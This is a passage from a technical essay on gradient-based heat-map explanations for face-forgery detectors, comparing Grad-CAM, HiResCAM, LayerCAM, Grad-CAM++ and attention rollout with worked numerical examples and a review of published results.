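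In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) analysed the same double role in transformers, where the tokens both carry information and determine the attention weights. They multiplied each input by its gradient and found that the products generally do not sum to the network's output, because the path through the attention weights adds a further term. Some attention heads therefore get too much or too little credit. They correct this by treating the attention weights as constants when computing the explanation. A gradient that stops at the attention maps already leaves out that path, so the elementwise heat-map there does not need this correction.

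### Limits of the decomposition

A skip connection around the attention layer would carry evidence that the attention map misses. If the network also sent the plain averages $\bar F_n$ to the classifier with weights $u_n$, the logit would contain an extra term $\sum_n u_n\bar F_n$, and the values of $h$ would sum to $y-b$ minus that term. The networks with attention that Silva and colleagues describe have no such connection. For any other detector, one can add up the heat-map before the ReLU and compare the total with $y-b$. A mismatch means that some evidence bypassed the attention or that a non-linear step follows the pooling.

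Hu and colleagues also allow max pooling over positions instead of average pooling. The products still add up to $y-b$, but for each pair of an attention map and a feature map, only the cell with the highest product has a nonzero gradient. The heat-map may then shrink to a few spots, and the gradient no longer shows what the other cells would have contributed.

The decomposition is also exact only for cells of the grid, and each cell depends on a wide area of the image. A cell over the cheek may be bright because of the jawline. Draelos and Carin claim that their method highlights only locations the model used, but their proof extends only to the last feature maps. They justify enlarging the grid to the size of the image by observing that typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish which pixels mattered.

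$h$ also does not predict how the score would change if somebody painted over a region of the face. The paint would change the feature maps, which would change the attention maps, and a feature at one cell may respond to paint at another. The layers before the attention are non-linear, so even a gradient that is correct for slight changes in the pixels can be wrong for large ones. A region with a large $h$ contributed a large part of the score in the detector's computation, but painting over it might lower the score by more or less than $h$.

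### If the pooled vector has unit length

The exact decomposition also depends on the classifier receiving the pooled table unchanged. Hu and colleagues mention no rescaling in their method section, but the Chinese-language blog post describes PyTorch code for their design that scales the table to length 1 and multiplies it by 100, which changes what the heat-map means.

Let $p$ be the pooled table written as one long vector and $\lVert p\rVert$ its length. With a multiplier $c$, the logit becomes

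$$y = b + c\,\frac{w\cdot p}{\lVert p\rVert}.$$

Doubling every attention value doubles $p$ but leaves the logit unchanged. Euler's theorem concerns functions for which multiplying every input by $t$ multiplies the output by $t^d$. For such a function, the inputs times their derivatives add up to $d$ times the output. Without the rescaling, $y-b$ has $d=1$ in the attention values, which gives the earlier result. With it, $d=0$ and

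$$\sum_k\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(i,j)} = 0,$$

however high or low the logit is. The signed square root in the same code doesn't alter this, because doubling the attention still leaves the final vector unchanged.

Working out the gradient shows what the cells now measure. Each cell adds its own part $p_{ij}$ to the pooled vector. Ignoring the square root, and as long as $y$ differs from $b$,

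$$h(i,j) = (y-b)\left(\frac{w\cdot p_{ij}}{w\cdot p} - \frac{p\cdot p_{ij}}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\right).$$

The first fraction is the cell's share of the class evidence, and the second is its share of the vector's length. Each set of shares adds up to 1. When $y$ is above $b$, a cell is bright if its share of the evidence is larger than its share of the length, and negative if it is smaller.

If every cell contributed the same features with the same attention, all the differences would be zero and the heat-map would be blank, even if the detector gave the face a very high "fake" score. Real faces are never that uniform, but a generator that leaves similar traces across the whole face comes closer to this case than one that alters only the mouth. Any map that isn't blank must contain both positive and negative cells, so even a genuine face with a very low "fake" score will have bright patches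 in its "fake" heat-map after the ReLU. Rescaling each map to its own maximum, as is usual for display, makes these patches as vivid as those on a forged face.

Ali and colleagues found nearly the same effect in layer normalisation, a step in transformers that subtracts the mean from a set of values and divides by their standard deviation. When they passed the products of input and gradient back through this step, the total shrank to $\epsilon/(\epsilon+\mathrm{Var})$ of its previous value, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the values and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They call this a "relevance collapse" and avoid it by treating the divisor as a constant in the backward pass.

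The same remedy works for attention pooling. With $\lVert p\rVert$ held constant, the contributions again add up to $y-b$, or to half of it if the code takes the square root first. They then divide up the score but no longer give its true rate of change, because in the real detector any change in attention also changes $\lVert p\rVert$. Ali and colleagues report that their version beat existing methods on most of their tasks, which involved text, handwritten digits and molecules but no forgeries.

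### Which depth carries the signal

These results all hold wherever the attention layer sits, as long as only pooling and a linear classifier follow it. They don't show whether the features at that depth still contain traces of a forgery. Most of the recent evidence comes from studies of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Most of these studies use a version whose image encoder is a 24-layer transformer.

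Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection*, left CLIP unchanged and trained eight classifiers, one on every third layer, to tell real images from generated ones. The middle layers generally did better than the earliest and the last. The best layer depended on the generator, and was the 12th for images from ADM and the 18th for images from BigGAN. In a plot of 300 real and 300 generated images, the two groups were easiest to separate in the middle layers and largely indistinguishable in the first five.

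A further experiment suggests why the last layers do worse. Park and colleagues scrambled the content of images without changing the correct label, either by shuffling pieces of each image or by mixing pieces from different images, always real with real and generated with generated. Accuracy held up in most layers but fell noticeably in the later ones, which implies that those layers depend on what the image shows. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) gives a matching explanation, that training pushes CLIP's final output to ignore fine variations in appearance that don't alter the meaning.

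In *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by another method. They blurred each image slightly and measured how far CLIP's representation of it moved, assuming it would move further for generated images than for real ones. The difference between real and generated images was largest in the intermediate layers. They chose layer 13 using images from one benchmark and used it on a second as well. The area under the curve was 0.93 on the first and 0.89 on the second. In *Leveraging Failed Samples* (2025), layer 12 gave the highest average accuracy. *Unraveling Hidden Representations* (2025) also found that the first and last layers performed poorly.

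The agreement is impressive, but these studies all examine the same family of pretrained models. Park and colleagues and Huang and colleagues also use the single token that summarises the whole image, so their results don't show whether a heat-map from the middle layers would highlight the right place. Park and colleagues designed their detector for fully generated images and expect edited images, which include face swaps, to require different techniques. *Lightweight Generalized DeepFake Face Detection with WAVIE* (2026) deals with faces and favours intermediate features because the final output may miss subtle artifacts, but it gives this as a reason for its design, not as a measured result.

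Designers of convolutional forgery detectors have had the same concern. Zhao and colleagues compute their attention maps from deep features but add texture from shallow layers, so that subtle differences aren't lost in the deeper layers. *Deepfake Detection with Spatio-Temporal Consistency and Attention* applies attention early because texture dominates the shallow features.

In *Weakly Supervised Object Detection with 2D and 3D Regression Neural Networks*, Dubost, Adams and colleagues (2019) trained networks to count enlarged perivascular spaces, a type of tiny brain lesion, and used heat-maps to find them. They used the last convolutional layer to make Grad-CAM more comparable with the other methods they tested, but observed, without giving figures, that maps from the first layers highlighted large brain structures and didn't help with detection. This is compatible with the CLIP results,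 in which the earliest layers also did badly. Neither the lesion study nor the CLIP studies support explaining a detector at its first layers, and Dubost and colleagues don't report how the middle layers did.

Their own method shows that a deep layer can have high resolution. It adds an upsampling path to the network, so the last feature maps match the scan's resolution and small lesions can appear in the heat-map. For small forgery traces, this would make the cells smaller, but it would not fix the loss of fine detail that the CLIP studies describe.

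The CLIP studies don't justify simply taking the gradient of an existing detector at a middle layer, because Park and colleagues trained a new classifier at each depth. Their method shows what information is present at that depth, whereas the gradient of a finished detector shows only what affects its final logit. If the later layers discard a trace, the gradient with respect to that trace is zero at the middle layer too. Moving the heat-map back also puts more non-linear layers between it and the logit, and Draelos and Carin stress that their guarantee doesn't extend to such layers.

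The evidence better supports moving the detector's own attention and classifier to an earlier layer. Dang and colleagues' face-manipulation detector applies its attention mask in the middle of the network, but several blocks follow, so the products of mask and gradient needn't add up to the score. A detector that pooled middle-layer features and classified them with a single linear layer would keep the exact decomposition, but would lose any accuracy the later layers add.

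## From gradients to a heat-map: the weighted sum and its variants

Back-propagating to the attention maps gives one signed number for every cell of every map, so a detector with 32 maps on a 10 by 10 grid produces 3,200 numbers. A heat-map holds only one value per cell, so some information must be discarded, and the choice of what to discard can determine which part of the face the heat-map highlights.

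### The procedure, step by step

1. Choose the score, normally the logit for "fake" or for "real". The heat-map then explains only that class.
2. Back-propagate to the chosen layer, which gives a derivative for every cell of every map. The derivatives miss the effect of large changes, except where the score is linear in the maps.
3. Weight the maps. Pooled-gradient weighting discards where in the map the gradient was high, low or negative. Elementwise weighting keeps this information.
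4. Sum over the maps. This leaves one number per cell and discards which pattern produced it. Evidence for and against forgery in the same cell cancels.
5. Drop the negatives. A cell that counted against the class now looks the same as a cell that didn't count at all.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image. Interpolation adds no information, but it hides the borders between cells, so a 7 by 7 grid can look as if it had a measurement at every pixel.
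7. Rescale the values and colour them. Most software divides by the largest value in the image, which discards how much evidence there was in total.

The order of steps 5 and 6 matters slightly, because setting negative values to zero before enlarging the map makes the bright patches a little wider. If two neighbouring cells have the values 1 and −0.5, the point halfway between them gets 0.5 in that order and 0.25 in the reverse order.

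### Four cells worked by hand

A made-up detector, small enough to check by hand, shows how much depends on step 3. Its grid has four cells, with a and b on the forehead and c and d on the mouth. Each region has its own attention map. The first feature map responds to blending seams and the second to unusually smooth skin.

| Map | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map $A_1$ (forehead) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
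| Attention map $A_2$ (mouth) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature map $F_1$ (seam) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature map $F_2$ (smoothness) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A seam counts towards "fake" in both regions, so $w_{11} = w_{21} = 1$. Smoothness counts towards "fake" at the mouth, where a real face has fine detail, and against it on the forehead, so $w_{22} = 1$ and $w_{12} = -1$. The constant $b$ is 0. On the forehead, attention pooling gives 1 for a seam and 0.5 for smoothness, and at the mouth it gives 0 for a seam and 0.5 for smoothness. The logit for "fake" is therefore $1 - 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1$.

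The formula from the previous section gives the gradient at each attention map, with the feature maps held fixed:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_1} = \tfrac14(F_1 - F_2) = [1,\,-0.5,\,-0.5,\,0], \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_2} = \tfrac14(F_1 + F_2) = [1,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0].$$

The averages are 0 and 0.5. Pooled-gradient weighting therefore ignores the forehead map and gives half of the mouth map, $[0, 0, 0.5, 0.5]$.

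The gradients at the feature maps, with the attention maps held fixed, are $[0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25]$ for the seam and $[-0.25, -0.25, 0.25, 0.25]$ for smoothness. Their averages are 0.25 and 0, so smoothness gets zero weight and the heat-map is $[1, 0, 0, 0]$.

Elementwise weighting gives $[1, -0.5, 0.5, 0]$ at either layer. At the attention maps, the forehead contributes $[1, -0.5, 0, 0]$ and the mouth contributes $[0, 0, 0.5, 0]$. At the feature maps, the seam contributes $[1, 0, 0, 0]$ and smoothness contributes $[0, -0.5, 0.5, 0]$.

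We can check which result is right by setting both features to zero at one cell at a time, with the attention fixed. The logit starts at 1. It falls to 0 when we do this at cell a, rises to 1.5 at b, falls to 0.5 at c, and stays at 1 at d.

| Heat-map before the ReLU | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled-gradient weighting, attention maps | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pooled-gradient weighting, feature maps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
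| Elementwise weighting, either layer | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fall in the logit after deleting the cell's features | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The pooled map at the attention layer is dark at the most important cell and equally bright at c and d, even though d has no effect. This happens because each average includes cells that its attention map doesn't cover. Half of the mouth map's weight comes from the gradient at cell a, so a seam on the forehead brightens the mouth. The forehead map loses its weight partly because of the smoothness at c, which is part of the mouth.

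All three heat-maps add up to 1, the value of the logit, so a matching total doesn't show that the evidence is in the right cells.

Silva and colleagues describe their weighting in two ways. In this example, the elementwise version would make the forehead brightest, while the pooled-gradient version at the attention maps would mark only the mouth. An examiner would therefore look at different parts of the same face depending on the version used.

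### The case against averaging

Draelos and Carin call elementwise weighting at a convolutional layer HiResCAM. They object that Grad-CAM's single weight per map can't change the sign of individual cells, and this objection applies to the four-cell detector. Smoothness needs opposite signs on the forehead and at the mouth, and the two average to zero. *MetaCAM* (2023), which combines several heat-map methods, describes another form of the problem, where a cell with a negative gradient receives a positive weight because the rest of its map outweighs it.

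Elementwise weighting provably avoids this when a single fully connected layer follows the last convolution. That layer computes the logit by multiplying every cell of every feature map by its own weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. The derivative of the logit with respect to a cell's value is therefore the weight for that value. Multiplying the two gives the term that the network added to the logit, and summing over the maps gives the cell's total contribution. Grad-CAM replaces all the weights for one feature map with their average, so its products are not the terms the network used.

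The proof requires the gradient of the raw logit to be taken at the last convolutional layer, with only one fully connected layer between the two. If the network averages each feature map before that fully connected layer, the gradient is uniform across each map, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical heat-maps. Draelos and Carin list the common image classifiers ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as examples. If several fully connected layers follow the last convolutional layer, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee.

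The dispute therefore makes no difference at the last layer for many standard detectors. It does matter with attention pooling, because the attention maps give each cell its own multiplier. With the attention held fixed, the four-cell detector meets the conditions of the proof.

"Contribution" here means net contribution. If a seam added 0.5 to the logit at some cell and smooth skin in the same cell subtracted 0.5, HiResCAM would leave the cell dark, although the network had used both. Deleting the whole cell would not change the logit, but deleting only the seam would lower it.

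Draelos and Carin measured how much the two methods differ on 1,449 photographs of everyday objects. They used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the final averaging, because the two methods would otherwise agree. The average distance between Grad-CAM's map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the network and the class of object. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero, because the true contributions are calculated with the same formula.

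However, Draelos and Carin also found that Grad-CAM's heat-maps overlapped better with the outlines of the objects than HiResCAM's did, by 29.4% to 28.9% in one network and 31.8% to 29.1% in the other. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of heat-maps and judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. For dogs, they chose the Grad-CAM map as the bigger one in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM map in 14%. Draelos and Carin suspect that Grad-CAM's averaging spreads the map beyond the regions the network used, and that the larger map happens to cover more of the object. An examiner who chose between the methods by eye could easily prefer the less faithful one. In chest scans, the same effect made it look as if a network had used the heart and the body wall to find lung abnormalities.

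Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derives elementwise weighting from game theory. The Shapley value divides a total among the players who produced it. It credits each player with the average change in the total when that player joins, over every possible order of joining. Here the players are the cells of the grid and the total is the logit. Exact Shapley values usually take far too long to compute, but Cai proves that they equal the elementwise products if the logit is replaced by its linear approximation around the actual maps. The four-cell detector needs no approximation, because each cell changes the logit by the same amount whichever cells joined before it. Its Shapley value is therefore its entry in the elementwise map. In a network with non-linear layers after the chosen maps, the result is only as accurate as the linear approximation, so Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM,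 adds second derivatives.

### LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++

Two other variants change the weights by treating negative gradients as irrelevant. Let $X_k$ be a map at the chosen layer, whether a feature map or an attention map, and let $g_k(i,j)$ be the derivative of the logit with respect to its value at one cell. LayerCAM, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2021, computes

$$\text{heat-map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(g_k)\odot X_k\Big).$$

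LayerCAM resembles HiResCAM but sets negative gradients to zero before the sum. In the four-cell example it gives $[1, 0, 0.5, 0]$, the same as HiResCAM after the final ReLU. The two differ when a cell contains evidence in both directions. Suppose cell b also had a faint seam, with $F_1 = 1$. The seam would add 0.25 to the logit and the smoothness would still subtract 0.5, so HiResCAM would give −0.25 and leave the cell dark. LayerCAM at the feature maps would keep only the seam and give 0.25. It would mark the cell as evidence for forgery even though removing the cell would raise the "fake" logit. At the attention maps LayerCAM would give 0, because the gradient there already combines both features. Unlike HiResCAM, LayerCAM can therefore give different maps at the two layers.

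LayerCAM was designed to give finer detail. According to Eshghi and colleagues, it computes maps at several depths and fuses them, taking detail from the shallow layers and class evidence from the deep ones. Keeping only positive gradients may outline an object more fully, but the values can then no longer be read as shares of a forgery detector's score.

Grad-CAM++ keeps one weight per map but changes how it calculates the weight. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, were worried about patterns that occupy little space. In an illustration with 80 cells, three feature maps respond to parts of the same object, in 15, 4 and 2 cells, and the derivative is 1 wherever a map responds. Grad-CAM weights them 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest pattern nearly disappears from the picture. A small blending fault next to a large area of odd texture could fade in the same way.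 Their remedy is to weight the positive gradients cell by cell before adding them up:

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_k(i,j)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(g_k(i,j)\big), \qquad \alpha_k(i,j) = \frac{1}{2 + g_k(i,j)\sum_{i',j'}X_k(i',j')}.$$

The heat-map is again the ReLU of the sum of $w_kX_k$. In the 80-cell illustration, the weights are 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5, much closer together than Grad-CAM's.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that real networks rarely behave like the illustration. In VGG-16, the second term in the denominator was usually tiny compared with 2. For one sample image, most of the $\alpha$ values lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and the pattern held across 10,000 images. If every $\alpha$ is about one half, it is a constant factor that rescaling the heat-map removes. Grad-CAM++ then reduces to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set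 to zero before averaging. It also loses its correction for small patterns, because the weights in the illustration would return to the ratio 15 to 4 to 2.

Lerma and Lucas point out that the derivation has only one equation per class to solve for many $\alpha$ values, so there are infinitely many solutions, and that it treats the $\alpha$ values as constants although they depend on the maps. The denominator can also come close to zero. Across Lerma and Lucas's images, $\alpha$ ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000.

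Their comparison used 4,219 images that VGG-16 had classified correctly with a probability above 0.5. They dimmed each image wherever its heat-map was dark and recorded the probability that the network still assigned to the right class. With heat-maps for the logit, Grad-CAM++ kept 1.24 times as much of that probability as Grad-CAM, and the simple version that uses only positive gradients kept 1.16 times as much. With heat-maps for the probability, the figures were 1.27 and 1.25. Most of the improvement therefore comes from ignoring negative gradients.

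That choice is less attractive for a forgery detector. Grad-CAM++ gives $[1.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0]$ at the feature maps of the four-cell example. Cells b and c are equally bright, although smoothness is evidence of a genuine face at b and of a forged one at c. Averaging only the positive gradients gives $[1, 0.25, 0.25, 0]$, which is the same heat-map after rescaling.

Lerma and Lucas also came across software that uses only positive gradients but still calls the method Grad-CAM. "Grad-CAM heat-maps" in a paper that doesn't give the formula may therefore come from either the original method or this variant.

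### What averaging still offers

The best argument for averaging is that it reduces noise. Cai notes that gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, whereas the maps reliably preserve the layout of the image. Using one weight per map keeps that layout intact and limits the effect of a bad gradient at any single cell. If the errors at the 49 cells of a 7 by 7 grid were independent, averaging would shrink the typical error by a factor of 7. *Poly-CAM* (2022), which also combines several layers, avoids back-propagated gradients entirely because they are noisy.

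Averaging reduces noise on the assumption that the gradient should be the same everywhere. *There and Back Again* (2020) observes that Grad-CAM applies the same gradient vector at every location, whatever the image contains there. If the network treats locations differently, averaging removes that difference along with the noise.

The amount of noise in the gradient depends on the layers between the attention maps and the logit. With attention pooling followed by a linear classifier, the gradient at an attention map is an exact weighted sum of feature values. It has no noise to remove, so averaging only loses information. Averaging is more useful when several non-linear layers come before the logit. Eshghi and colleagues describe gradients as noisier in shallow layers, and the elementwise products also lose their guarantee there. Averaging is therefore easier to defend at an intermediate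 layer of an ordinary network than at the attention maps of the detector that Silva and colleagues describe.

### Logit, probability or loss

The choice of score in the first step affects both the strength of the gradient and its sign. For a detector with logits $z_f$ for "fake" and $z_r$ for "real", the softmax probability of "fake" has the derivative

$$\frac{\partial p_f}{\partial x} = p_f(1-p_f)\left(\frac{\partial z_f}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_r}{\partial x}\right),$$

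where $x$ is any value in the chosen maps. The factor in front is at most 0.25. It is 0.03 for a probability of 0.97 and about 0.00005 when the "fake" logit is 10 above the "real" one. A detector that is nearly certain therefore has almost no gradient at the probability.

With two classes this factor is the same for every cell, so rescaling should restore the heat-map unless the factor is too small. In single precision, which networks commonly use, the sigmoid of a logit above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, so the factor becomes 0 and the heat-map is blank. The map dims well before that point if the software adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

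The logit avoids the vanishing factor, but two trained networks can give the same probabilities for every face near a given one and still have very different logit gradients. Lerma and Lucas (2023) show why in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*: adding the same quantity to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if the quantity varies with the input. They prefer the probability in general, but recommend the logit for Grad-CAM and other methods prone to vanishing gradients. The evidence is mixed, since *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that CAM-type methods tended to do better when they explained probabilities.

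For a forgery detector with two logits, explaining their difference, $z_f - z_r$, avoids both problems, because a shift common to both logits cancels and no factor shrinks the gradient as the detector becomes more certain. A single-output detector needs no change because its logit already serves as this difference. Eshghi and colleagues review Finer-CAM, which applies a similar idea to classifiers with many classes. It explains why the logit for one class is higher than that for a similar class, and this improved localisation for bird species and car models. A forgery detector has only one other class, so nobody has to choose which class to compare against, as they do when there are many.

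Explaining the loss is riskier because its gradient has the opposite sign to that of the correct class's probability. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it falls when the probability rises. In the four-cell example, the probability of "fake" is 0.73, and the loss for the label "fake" has a derivative of −0.27 with respect to the logit. The elementwise map becomes roughly $[-0.27, 0.13, -0.13, 0]$. After the ReLU and rescaling, it is $[0, 1, 0, 0]$, and the only bright cell is the one that counted against forgery. Reversing the sign before the ReLU corrects the map. Computing the loss for the label "real" also corrects it, because the two reversals cancel. Silva and colleagues mention the loss in their caption without saying which label or sign they used, so anyone reproducing the method from the caption could map the evidence for the wrong class.

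### "Fake", "real" and evidence against

With a single-output detector, it matters which class the heat-map explains, even when the loss isn't used. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attention IoU*, a study of bias in face classifiers, that standard Grad-CAM explains only the positive class of such a network. If the positive class is "fake" and the detector classifies a face as real, the default heat-map still highlights the regions that suggested forgery. A reader would naturally take these regions as the reason for the verdict, although they are evidence against it.

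Serianni and colleagues take the gradient of the absolute value $|y|$ instead. This reverses the gradient only when the logit is negative, so the heat-map always explains the predicted class. However, the heat-map can change abruptly when the logit crosses zero. If the constant in the four-cell detector were −1.1 instead of 0, the logit would be −0.1 and the classification "real". The heat-map would switch from $[1, 0, 0.5, 0]$ to $[0, 0.5, 0, 0]$, even though no cell's contribution had changed. The method also assumes that the detector classifies a face as forged whenever the logit is above zero. A platform that acts only above a probability of 0.9 would get an explanation of "fake" for many faces it had let through.

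A map that showed both directions would be safer, with one colour for evidence of forgery and another for evidence that the face is genuine. In the four-cell example, the values after the ReLU add up to 1.5, although the logit is only 1. The ReLU removes the 0.5 of evidence for a genuine face, so the map overstates the evidence for forgery. A two-colour map would also distinguish cell b, which counted towards a genuine face, from cell d, which had no influence.

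Taking absolute values doesn't solve this, because b and c would then have the same brightness. Eshghi and colleagues raise the same concern about Abs-CAM, a variant that takes the absolute values of the gradients to reduce noise.

A two-colour map works best with elementwise weighting. With pooled-gradient weighting, a cell's negative value may come from evidence elsewhere in the face, so the colour for negative values would not reliably show evidence against forgery in that cell.

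### Rescaling each image

The final step stretches each heat-map over the full range of colours. The usual formula divides by the largest value after dropping the negatives. In another common version, min–max rescaling, the software subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range:

$$s = \frac{\max(0,h)}{h_{\max}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad s = \frac{h-h_{\min}}{h_{\max}-h_{\min}}.$$

*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) finds both formulas in published work on class activation mapping. Both discard the overall strength of the evidence. Suppose a second face produced the same pattern of feature values in the four-cell detector, but each a hundred times smaller. Its logit would be 0.01 and its probability of "fake" 0.5025, compared with 0.73 for the first face, yet the two heat-maps would be identical after rescaling.

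The forensic procedure of Silva and colleagues crops the regions where the heat-map exceeds a threshold. If the software applies the threshold after rescaling the heat-map, any face with some positive value will produce a crop, however weak the evidence.

Min–max rescaling can also move the zero point. The elementwise map $[1, -0.5, 0.5, 0]$ becomes $[1, 0, 0.67, 0.33]$, and cell d appears to matter although deleting it changes nothing. Setting negative values to zero before rescaling avoids this. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) found the problem in real data, where some maps have an exceptionally low minimum. Subtracting that minimum raises all the other values, so nearly the whole image seems to belong to the object. On a forged face, one patch with strong evidence of authenticity could make the rest of the face look suspicious.

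Very high values also cause problems. If one cell has a value of 10, rescaling shrinks values of 1 and 0.5 in other cells to 0.1 and 0.05, which readers could not tell apart on most colour scales. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that rescaled maps can be uninformative unless the software clips such outliers.

A common scale for all images would preserve the differences in strength. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) tested this for heat-maps of visual concepts, using 200 images with a synthetic tag and 200 without. Rescaling each image by its own minimum and maximum could look competitive on the images with the tag, but it substantially raised the values on the others. The common scale takes its limits from a set of example images. For a forgery detector, these could be faces known to be real or forged, and the colour bar could show the contribution in units of the logit. Many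 maps would then look pale, which is appropriate when the detector has little evidence. The scale would hold only for that detector, since another network's logits may have a different range.

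## Attention gradients in transformer detectors

The detector of Silva and colleagues multiplies feature maps by attention maps once, just before its classifier. A transformer does something similar in every layer, usually in several heads at once, and the attention weights in each row of a head's matrix must add up to one. The gradient at this matrix has a simple formula, but its sign is harder to interpret than at a convolutional attention map. Producing a single heat-map also requires merging the results from many heads and layers.

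### The gradient of one attention head

An attention head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The score $s_{ij}$ is the inner product of token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key, divided by a constant. A softmax turns each row of scores into the attention weights $A_{ij}$, and the head's output at position $i$ is the weighted mix of the value vectors $V_j$:

$$O_i = \sum_j A_{ij}V_j, \qquad\text{or } O = AV.$$

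The weight $A_{ij}$ affects the logit $y$ only through $O_i$, where it multiplies $V_j$. Its gradient is therefore

$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = \Big\langle \frac{\partial y}{\partial O_i},\, V_j\Big\rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching components and adds the results. The gradient is large and positive if adding token $j$'s value vector to the output at position $i$ would strongly raise the logit. In attention pooling, the gradient was a sum of feature values times classifier weights. Here the value vector replaces the feature values, and $\partial y/\partial O_i$ replaces the classifier weights. Classifier weights are the same for every face, but $\partial y/\partial O_i$ changes from image to image because non-linear layers follow.

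The product $A_{ij}g_{ij}$ is token $j$'s first-order contribution to position $i$ through that head. Suppose a head gives the forehead, mouth and cheek of a face attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the gradients of the "fake" logit are −0.1, 2.0 and 0.5. The products are −0.07, 0.40 and 0.05. A map of the raw attention would be brightest at the forehead, even though the forehead slightly lowers the logit and most of the increase comes from the mouth.

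The products in one row add up to $\langle \partial y/\partial O_i, O_i\rangle$, the first-order contribution of the head's whole output at that position. They don't add up to the logit, because residual connections carry information past the head and the later layers are non-linear. The products also leave out a token's influence on the attention weights through the queries and keys.

### Weights that must add up to one

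Unlike a detector with attention pooling, a softmax can't raise one attention value without lowering another. If the weights in a row change by small amounts $\delta_j$, these must sum to zero, and the logit changes by $\sum_j g_{ij}\delta_j$. Adding a constant $c$ to every gradient in the row adds $c\sum_j\delta_j = 0$ to this change, so the constant doesn't affect how much the detector can change the logit by shifting its attention.

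Adding a constant to the gradients can change their signs. With 0.2 added, the gradients in the example become 0.1, 2.2 and 0.7, and the products become 0.07, 0.44 and 0.07. The forehead now appears to support "fake", yet moving 0.1 of the attention from the forehead to the mouth raises the logit by 0.21 with or without the added constant.

Such constants occur in real networks because many transformers add the same bias vector $b$ to every value. Since the attention weights sum to one, the bias reaches $O_i$ unchanged, and moving it into the next layer's bias would not alter any output of the network. The move would, however, subtract $\langle\partial y/\partial O_i, b\rangle$ from every gradient in the row. Two copies of a detector can therefore give identical scores for every image but have different negative gradients, so a method that drops the negatives can produce different heat-maps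 for them.

Subtracting the row's attention-weighted average gradient removes the constant. The result is also the gradient at the scores before the softmax:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\Big(g_{ij} - \sum_m A_{im}g_{im}\Big).$$

In the example, the average is 0.38 and the three values are −0.336, 0.324 and 0.012. They measure how the score would change if the head attended more to one patch at the expense of the rest. But they always sum to zero, so any row that isn't all zeros has both positive and negative values, however strong the evidence for forgery. The pooled vector of unit length had the same drawback. The values therefore can't be used to divide the score among the patches.

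### Attention rollout

In the deeper layers of a transformer, the token at the mouth's position also carries information from other patches, which earlier layers have mixed in. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect of this mixing in a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the raw attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

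Their remedy, attention rollout, follows the mixing back to the input. It averages each layer's attention over the heads, adds the identity matrix $I$ in equal parts to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A_l = \tfrac12 A_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots \hat A_1.$$

The heat-map is usually the row of the class token, an extra token whose final vector goes to the classifier. In a made-up two-layer network, the mouth token attends only to the cheek in layer 1, and the class token attends only to the mouth in layer 2. In each layer, all other tokens attend only to themselves. The raw attention in layer 2 gives the mouth all the weight. Rollout gives 0.25 to the mouth, 0.25 to the cheek and the remaining 0.5 to the class token. The mouth and cheek get equal weight because half of what the mouth token passes on came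 from the cheek.

In the verb experiment, rollout raised the correlation in the last layer to 0.71. The benefit was much smaller in a larger model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. Abnar and Zuidema found that that model's input gradients had a correlation of 0.13 with rollout weights and 0.09 with raw attention weights.

Rollout does not use the classifier, so its heat-map is the same for "fake" and "real". This is a particular problem for detectors built on a frozen network. In *Deepfake Geography*, Yerzhanuly (2025) trained only the final layer of a pretrained vision transformer to recognise AI-generated satellite images. The detector classified 95.11% of the test images correctly, compared with 87.02% for a convolutional network trained the same way. Its attention matrices are the same as those of the original network, which had never learned to detect forgeries, so rollout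 would give the same heat-map for both networks. What the detector learned is in the final layer, which affects the explanation only through the gradient. Yerzhanuly used the gradient-based relevance update of Chefer, Gur and Wolf.

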